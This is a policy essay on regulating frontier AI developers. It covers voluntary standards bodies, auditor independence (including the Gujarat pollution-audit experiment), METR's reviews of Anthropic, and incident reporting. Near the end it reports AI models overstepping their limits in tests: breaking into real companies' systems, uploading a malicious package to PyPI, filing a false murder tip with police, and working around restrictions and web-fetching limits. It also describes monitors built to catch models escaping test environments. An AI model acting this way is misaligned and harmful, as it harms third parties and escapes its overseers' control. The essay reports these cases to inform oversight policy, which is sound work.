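Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so, like reactor operators, they can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could. But King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced economic competition among the reactor operators in INPO. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a rival, whereas an AI developer that delays a model by six months might lose many.

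Spending five years on persuasion, as INPO did, would also be dangerous in AI, because a developer could release several generations of models in that time. Gunningham and Sinclair's exception for catastrophic harm therefore applies. They also advise against starting gently where a regulator has only one chance to influence a firm.

Whether a voluntary commitment holds also depends on the kind of harm it covers. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can complain, sue or leave, so the developer already has reasons to prevent such losses, as chemical firms had reasons to prevent accidents. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will have no dealings with the developer and may find it hard to prove what part the model played, which makes the harm more like unregulated pollution. The chemical industry's experience suggests that developers will keep promises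 to protect their customers from losses more reliably than promises to prevent deaths among strangers, although liability could narrow the gap.

When harms are rare, outsiders may also not find out that self-regulation is failing. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304 serious accidents to analyse, but AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for a similar study. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care members lagged behind non-members because federal law made both groups report their emissions. Without such data, they write, a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. So even a private scheme that needs no public punishment may need a legal duty to disclose, or its failures could go unnoticed for years.

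Private parties can also act as the enforcer. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies timber from sustainably managed forests, and its power comes from customers who refuse to buy uncertified timber. King argues that effective programmes rely on either the threat of regulation or pressure from non-governmental organisations. Large customers or insurers could similarly insist that AI developers meet a safety standard. But these customers and insurers would probably push hardest to reduce risks to themselves, which again leaves out much of the harm to strangers.

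### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body for the most capable models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by US brokerages that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. US law requires most brokerages to belong to FINRA, so they can't keep operating as before if it expels them.

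In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis described a body that would design tests for dangerous abilities and run some of them with federal agencies. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

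Hassabis therefore wanted the state involved, with federal oversight of the body and, later, legal force behind its tests. He did not say when the tests would gain legal force or who would decide that they were good enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

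FINRA shows that public backing doesn't guarantee strict enforcement. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms and so has an interest in the matter, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

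An AI standards body may begin without the state. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The White House had earlier drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, according to reporting by The Information summarised in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. That effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

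The companies plan to open the Standards Authority for Frontier AI at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners have not decided whether it would test models itself, and they do not expect its first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers.

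This plan has more outside checking than the original Responsible Care, but unlike INPO, the association would have no regulator to which it could refer a member that ignored it. A careless company could also stay out. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another, so the association might struggle to punish even its own members. An agreement to slow down together could face similar antitrust objections. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty on companies to fix the faults testers find.

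David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, took the opposite view in September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeals would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). His dare is a fair test of whether they can act alone, but it doesn't reliably test their sincerity, because a company can sincerely want a rule that it would lose money by following alone. Each of the four companies is in that position in the example of the $100 million safeguard, where each would prefer a rule that bound them all.

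State law could help enforce the new body's standards. If a developer wrote them into its published safety framework, California's attorney general could sue the developer for breaking them. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Bennett thinks some brokerages would rather pay even larger fines than comply. A developer could also remove the standards from its framework if it found them inconvenient.

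## What does an audit need from the rest of the regime?

The value of an audit depends on who writes the standard, what the auditor may see, who hires the auditor and who has to act on the report. If the standard is the developer's own safety framework, for example, the developer can delete a rule, and the auditor can then no longer object to what the rule prohibited. An audit law can settle some of these matters itself, but the rest depend on other components of the regime. If a legislature cuts those components, the audits that remain may achieve very little.

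### Compliance, claims and risk

Auditors can ask whether a company followed its own framework, whether its statements about safety are true, or how dangerous its models are. People call all of these audits, but the same company can pass one and fail another.

An audit that checks whether a company follows its own safety framework can catch a company that ignores its rules, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague rules, unless a law or a standards body sets a minimum. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are mainly of this kind. Suppose two developers run filters against requests for help with weapons. The first company's framework says the filter must block 99% of test requests, and it blocks 98%. The second company's framework calls for "appropriate safeguards", and its filter blocks 60%. The auditor has to report a deviation at the first company but may find none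 at the second, even though the second filter lets through twenty times as many requests.

An auditor of claims checks whether the evidence supports what the company says. This auditor would object if the second company announced that its filter blocks nearly everything, but would pass the company if it published the 60% figure, because that figure is true.

Most of METR's reviews of Anthropic have been audits of claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. In May 2026 METR reviewed the claims about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence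 about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research a great deal before it could automate all of it. A company can make all of these mistakes without breaking its framework, and an auditor who rejects its argument for low risk need not believe that the risk is high.

To audit the risk itself, an auditor has to assess it independently of what the company has promised or claimed. METR piloted this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An audit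 like this could expose the second company's weak filter even if its framework was vague and its published figures were honest. It is an audit only in a loose sense, though, because nobody has agreed how much risk is too much, so the auditor has to supply part of the standard.

### What auditors borrow

In the imagined case of the filter that nobody retested, the auditor needs four things from elsewhere before the lapse can lead to a repair, a withdrawal or a lawsuit:

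- A standard, which may come from a statute, a standards body or the company's framework. If no rule says that engineers must test the final version of the model, the auditor can mention the gap but can't call it a deviation.
- Access to evidence, which depends on duties to keep records, a right to read them, and employees who can speak without losing their jobs. An auditor who sees only a summary will read that the team tested the filter, and will have no reason to ask when.
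- Independence from the client, which depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. One who hopes for next year's contract may accept the company's assurance that the two versions were nearly identical.
- Someone who must respond. If no official, board or customer has to act, the company can publish the finding and go on selling the model.

An auditor's independence matters more when the response to its findings is severe. A company has a strong reason to corrupt an auditor whose report could close it down, but little reason if the findings have no consequences. A legislature that adds a power to withdraw models should therefore reconsider who pays the auditors.

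### The Gujarat audit experiment

The clearest evidence on independence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year, for which auditors visited three times a year to measure pollution. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees, and the state regulator recertified the teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked their readings. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

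Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants of the relevant class in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 of these plants for new rules, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
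- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

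Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors at those plants had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

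The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from honest firms volunteering for the scheme. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

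Regulators had more reason to trust a report of compliance under the new rules. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as compliant, but only about 56% were. If auditors never invented a violation, a report of compliance was correct about two times in three, and auditors reported only 35% of violations. Under the new rules, a report of compliance was correct about 92% of the time, and auditors reported about 86% of violations.

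Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues presume that managers expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. Managers had reason to worry about this, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. If the regulator had lacked that power, honest auditors might have made the reports accurate without reducing pollution.

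The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule depended on the others. If the fund had only paid auditors more, a plant could still have bribed them. If engineers had only repeated some readings, auditors known for leniency would still have attracted clients. And randomly assigned auditors can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost. This reasoning fits the evidence, though the experiment didn't test it directly. It implies that a legislature that copied only the cheapest of these rules might get much less than a proportionate share of the benefit.

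Illinois bars payments that depend on the audit's result, which addresses the crudest of Gujarat's problems. But if the developer chooses the auditor, the auditor may still want repeat business. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would help. Gujarat's repeat checks would be harder to copy. The particle limit there was a number, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, whereas two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a vague framework. Repeat checks would work better for plain facts, such as whether engineers tested a filter on the final model.

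### More inspections, little more compliance

The same researchers also tested whether Gujarat's regulator could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that they doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. According to the working paper, the regulator was more than twice as likely both to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations. But the plants improved their compliance only slightly.

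Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections failed because they went to the wrong plants, so the result does not by itself show that checks fail without effective penalties. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that inspections assigned by the staff reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

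Penalties probably still help explain the result. The regulator saved its severest measures for the worst polluters, so a random visit would often have found a plant that was over the limit but in no danger of closure. For such a plant, a citation may have been cheaper than cleaner equipment. The experiment didn't vary the penalties, so it can't show what heavier ones would have achieved. It supports the narrower conclusion that extra checks do little if most of the violations they find are too small for the regulator to act on.

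An AI auditor who gives every part of a framework equal time may record a dozen late documents and spend too few days on the one model that worries the company's own testers. Letting auditors choose where to look would help if they have good information. According to Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat's regulator targeted inspections well despite poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. An AI auditor could use incident reports and warnings from employees to decide where to start.

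### METR's work inside Anthropic

In 2026 METR carried out the deepest publicly known outside check of an AI developer's research. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took two and a half full-time people and about 15 interviews. Anthropic shared data including test scores for unreleased models, training measurements and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than METR expected. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models.

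Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

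Access to unreleased models changed what METR could conclude. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the trend was steady apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. The scores of the newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that the result came from the data rather than the auditors' prior opinions.

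METR's disagreement with Anthropic was mostly about how the company had described its position in August. In the public risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In the private version, Brinsa reports, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible if the central estimate was right, so an auditor checking compliance might have found nothing to report. METR could see how much the wording left out because it had both versions.

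### Who can see the evidence?

Giving an auditor deep access doesn't let the public check the auditor's work. Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, but METR kept control of its conclusions. METR was also allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

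Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's wish to keep its methods from competitors isn't a reason to keep them from an official who can protect secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. That would give the evidence to people who can act on it, without making it public.

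METR had less favourable terms in an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on Anthropic's internal report for evidence, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto weakens a favourable review even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones it has blocked. If four out of ten reviewers report serious problems and the company blocks three of those four reviews, the public sees six good reviews and one bad one. Giving reviewers the right to disclose that a review was blocked would remove most of this doubt.

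METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But it still depends on those companies for access. An evaluator that might not be invited back after a harsh report has a reason to be gentle, even if the company doesn't pay it, and only a legal right of access would remove that reason.

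Nobody outside Anthropic had a duty to respond to what METR found. METR's questions may still have helped prompt Anthropic's announcement, five days later, that it had met its threshold, but it is unclear from the public record how much was due to the questions and how much to the pressure of securities law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

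### How much assurance does an audit give?

Readers can tell little from the word "audit" about how thorough the examination was. To address this, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and several co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in 2026, which range from audits of limited duration to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company is reckless.

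METR's work in 2026 shows how much the basis for such confidence can vary within a single organisation.

| Check | Question | Main evidence | Important limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's pilot at four companies, February to March | How dangerous are AI agents inside the companies? | The most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought | The assessment covered one month |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Does Anthropic's report support its claims about misalignment? | The internal report alone | Anthropic could veto publication |
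| METR's assessment, November | How fast is Anthropic improving its models, and how much is due to AI? | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | No trials of unreleased models; Anthropic could redact |

All three relied on the companies' cooperation. METR said the practices in its 2025 pilot review would not have been robust against a developer who tried to game them. To withstand deception, an auditor would have to choose which records to examine, read logs that the company can't edit, and talk to employees whom the law protects. Whistleblower protection and record-keeping duties therefore matter more at the higher levels of assurance, where the auditor can no longer take the company's word. A legislature that removes them may also lower the highest level of assurance that any auditor can reach.

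High assurance takes more time and gives more outsiders access to secrets. It makes most sense where the company would lose a lot by admitting the truth, as when crossing a threshold triggers a pause. A quick check is enough for a rule that a company must publish a document by a certain date.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Hardly anyone is qualified yet to audit the most capable AI developers, which is a serious objection to making audits compulsory now. Anthropic said the lack of established organisations and procedures made even reviews of its own reports difficult. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks and examined one question at one company. A framework under California's law has to cover ten subjects. If each took as long, a full audit of one developer would take more than five person-years of work every year. That estimate is probably too high, since many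 of the subjects are simpler, but few organisations could supply even a third of that work.

If the law requires audits before competent auditors exist, developers will hire whoever is available, and the public may trust unreliable reports. A legislature could reasonably delay the requirement, or drop it and spend the money on a government testing body.

Gujarat's history supports part of this objection. The court's order created a supply of auditors, and 42 firms were working for the plants in the experiment's first year. They had the required degrees and certificates, yet their reports were so unreliable that the regulator barely read them. But many of the false reports stopped when the researchers changed how auditors got their work and pay. Waiting for a profession to appear would not have fixed those incentives, and a profession is unlikely to grow without paying clients.

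An auditor's skill matters more in AI than it did in Gujarat, because chemists already knew how to measure smoke, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model is deceiving its developer. A law could allow for this by starting with facts that an ordinary auditor can verify, such as test dates, access logs and whether managers followed the approval process, and leaving judgements about the risk itself to the few specialists who can make them. METR has already assessed four of the largest developers, and if one organisation did this work for the whole industry, it would probably overlook the same dangers at every company.

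## What does incident reporting need from the rest of the regime?

An auditor can use incident reports to decide where to look, but only if somebody noticed the incident and was willing to report it. A law that requires reports doesn't guarantee either. Once a report arrives, someone has to find out why the incident happened and persuade other developers to act on the findings.

The aviation industry learned from a crash that incident reports need to reach other companies. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a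 routine way to warn TWA's pilots.

### From an incident to a changed practice

An incident leads to better safety through five steps, and different components supply them.

| Step | What has to happen | What supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Someone recognises that something went wrong | Monitoring and records under a safety framework; employees and users |
| Disclosure | They tell someone outside who can use the information | The reporting duty, with whistleblower protection as a second route |
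| Investigation | Someone with access to the evidence works out the cause | An audit or a public investigator |
| Shared lesson | Other developers and their testers learn the cause | The authority that receives reports, or an industry body |
| Changed practice | Developers fix the weakness, including those who have not yet had an incident | Safety frameworks, liability and government powers |

United's near miss stopped at the fourth step. An incident changes what the industry does only if all five steps succeed, so if each succeeds 80% of the time, about a third of incidents lead to change (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A reporting duty covers only the second step, and even if that step always succeeded, the figure would rise only to 41%.

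The last step doesn't always need a new AI regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, argues that existing authorities could deal with some of the risks that incident reports reveal. A financial regulator, for example, might act on a report about an AI agent that made unauthorised trades. The paper adds that checking what those authorities can do would show where new legal powers are needed.

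### When a report is evidence against its author

In the imagined case of the filter that nobody retested, a company that reported the incident honestly would be admitting to the attorney general that it had broken its own framework. Anyone harmed could use the report to argue that the company had been careless. A company lawyer would therefore have good reason to advise saying as little as possible, or not investigating the cause too closely. Liability and penalties encourage companies to prevent incidents, but they can also discourage them from recording and reporting the ones that happen.

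US aviation dealt with this conflict by separating the organisation that receives reports from the one that punishes. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme and offered limited immunity to those who used it. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA agreed that year to let NASA, which had no power over them, collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Its staff remove identifying details before adding a report to the database, and they send alerts about urgent hazards.

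The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. It waives the fine or suspension only if the pilot filed a report within ten days, broke the rule by accident and had no other violation in the previous five years.

Danish air traffic controllers used to fear that a report could lead to punishment or end up in the newspapers. In 2001 parliament made the reports confidential and protected controllers who filed them within 72 hours, except in cases such as accidents and sabotage. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

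The increase shows how much Danish controllers had kept to themselves, since they obviously didn't start making 65 times as many mistakes. It doesn't show that flying became safer, because fatal accidents in Danish airspace were already too rare for a comparison over a few years to mean much. The US system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and US airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but over the same decades airlines also installed equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and rising ground. NASA warns against using its reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to file. There is good evidence that protecting people who report produces more disclosure, but the evidence that disclosure prevents accidents consists mainly of individual hazards that people fixed after a report.

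### What if silence costs nothing?

Critics of purely voluntary schemes argue that developers will report little unless the law punishes them for failing to report. Evidence from medical devices gives this argument some support. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that hospitals had reported fewer than 1% of their problems with devices to the federal regulator, and that the more serious a problem was, the less likely they were to report it. Four years later, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices.

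Denmark's law also supports the critics, because it made it an offence not to report incidents. The 980 reports don't show how many controllers reported because the law protected them and how many because they feared a penalty.

Aviation's reporting protections cover individuals, most of whom made an honest mistake, while AI reporting laws place the duty to report on companies. A company may have known about a weakness for months and decided it was too expensive to fix. If a prompt report let the company escape all liability, it could rely on reporting to protect itself and spend less on prevention.

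Punishing concealment and protecting disclosure may work best together, as a hypothetical company's choice shows. Suppose an incident would bring $5 million in claims if it became known. If the company hides the incident and is exposed, it pays these claims plus a $1 million penalty, the maximum for one violation in California. The chance of exposure is 10%, or 50% if the law protects whistleblowers. Protection for reports would cut the claims to $1 million, but only for a company that comes forward. With these figures, reporting has a lower expected cost than hiding only if the law protects both whistleblowers and reports.

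| Protections in the law | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $5 million | $0.6 million | Hide |
| For reports only | $1 million | $0.6 million | Hide |
| For whistleblowers only | $5 million | $3 million | Hide |
| Both | $1 million | $3 million | Report |

Neither protection alone changes the company's choice, but the two together do, so they are complements in this example. A legislature could instead rely on the penalty, but with a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $45 million. If a legislature enacted both protections and later repealed the one for whistleblowers, the company would go back to hiding the incident, even though the reporting duty had not changed.

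California's SB 53 includes the penalty and the whistleblower protection. It also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but it gives a company no immunity for what it reports. Immunity could leave injured people without compensation. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but let victims use the company's logs and call its staff as witnesses. That would make honest reports safer to write without hiding the facts. A company might then put less in its logs, however, so the rule would work better with a duty to keep records.

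NASA's other protection, anonymity, would be hard for an AI scheme to copy. A report about a misread clearance could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a report detailed enough to be useful would often identify the company. The scheme would have to depend more on legal limits on how people use reports than on hiding who wrote them.

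### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed misbehaviour by its own models, its competitor Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for incidents. It found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to GovTech, neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed at the time. The models were doing exercises that required breaking into a fictional company. They had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left a connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows.

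The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the unsearched records in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic had commissioned METR to investigate and given it wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Preparing for this outside investigation therefore helped Anthropic find records that its own search had missed.

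Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, Claude was checking for misbehaviour by other versions of Claude, so it may share their blind spots.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases, which it had found during the review that began in July. They were milder, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

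- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved killings. The model filled in the form and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached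 the police.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the tip and two days before the company published its account. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Police officials later met the company's representatives (Rosenberg, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026).

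The delay in reporting an incident includes the time taken to notice it and any time then taken to disclose it, and a reporting deadline limits only the second. The police could not tell that an AI model had written the unsigned tip in their spam records. Anthropic's logs were the only evidence, so the tip would probably have stayed unknown if the company had not searched them. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for a company that does not search its records.

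SB 53 probably didn't require any of these cases to be reported anyway. Nobody died or was injured, and although Claude misled a police website, the law's exception for deception concerns models that deceive their own developer. The broader definition in New York's June 2025 bill might have included the misconfigured test environment.

It is also unclear who should have had the duty to report. The same outside partner had built all four hacking tests, Anthropic ran the models, and other organisations owned the systems the models entered. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the EU's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the "many hands" problem. They argue that rules which rely on disclosure by providers don't solve it, because several organisations share responsibility for an agent. A duty on testing partners to report misconfigurations would have given Anthropic a second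 chance to learn of this one.

The disclosures led to changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that watches for models that probe or try to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly get internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October cases. Anthropic also said it was changing how it trains its models. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. Prokerala reports that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

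So an incident can go through all five steps without a legal duty to report it. This supports voluntary disclosure and suggests that removing a narrow reporting duty might do little harm. But Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had gone first. It also chose METR as the investigator and decided which details to publish. Companies that searched and kept quiet, or never searched, would not appear in this record.

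Reports filed under California's law can't yet fill that gap. The state does not appear to have published a count of those it received in 2026. SB 53 requires an anonymized, aggregated summary each year from 2027. Even then, a low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that little went wrong, that companies noticed little, or that the law's definition excluded most incidents.

### What incidents reveal about the tests

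Incidents reveal some of the dangers that evaluations miss because testers didn't think of them. Anthropic's hacking exercises measured whether Claude could break into a fictional company. Nobody was testing whether Claude would stop if the target turned out to be real, because everyone believed the exercises were sealed off. In one of the four incidents, a model disregarded the possibility that it was harming real systems, though Anthropic said this kind of behaviour had changed considerably in later models, according to SecurityWeek. The company was still most concerned about another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 went to considerable lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen outside parties installed the package, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems.

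Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. Testers can measure this by giving a model a task it can't complete without breaking a rule and recording how often it stops. They might not have known to write this test without the incidents. After engineers change the training, testers can run the test again to see whether the change worked, rather than wait for another incident.

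Incident reports can also help measure how good a developer's tests are, but an investigator needs the test records too. Suppose testers find 40 weaknesses in a model and engineers fix 35 of them before release. Over the next year, the other 5 cause incidents, and so do 15 weaknesses that the testers missed. The tests caught 40 of these 55 weaknesses, or about 73%, though the true share is lower if other missed weaknesses have yet to cause an incident. Counting only the weaknesses that caused incidents would give 5 out of 20, or 25%, because it leaves out the 35 that engineers fixed.

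Testers also need more detail than California's combined, anonymous summary provides. The summary may help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common, but nobody could build a new test from it. Publishing the full reports would also help attackers, which is one reason Anthropic gave for not naming the organisations in its October account. A government testing body could receive the details in confidence and share the resulting tests with other developers without revealing whose model had failed.

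### A review board for cyber and AI incidents

No public body in the United States has the standing job of investigating AI incidents. A bill in Congress would create one. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered it on 18 November, amid a series of technology outages. The Associated Press reported that month that the government and the affected companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. An independent board could check such statements, so that the public would not have to rely on the organisations whose systems had failed.

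The United States tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to study major cyberattacks. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a theft of US officials' emails. But the board had no power to demand documents, and its members included executives from companies whose competitors or customers it might investigate. The department dismissed all of the members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. A board established by statute would be harder for an administration to shut down.

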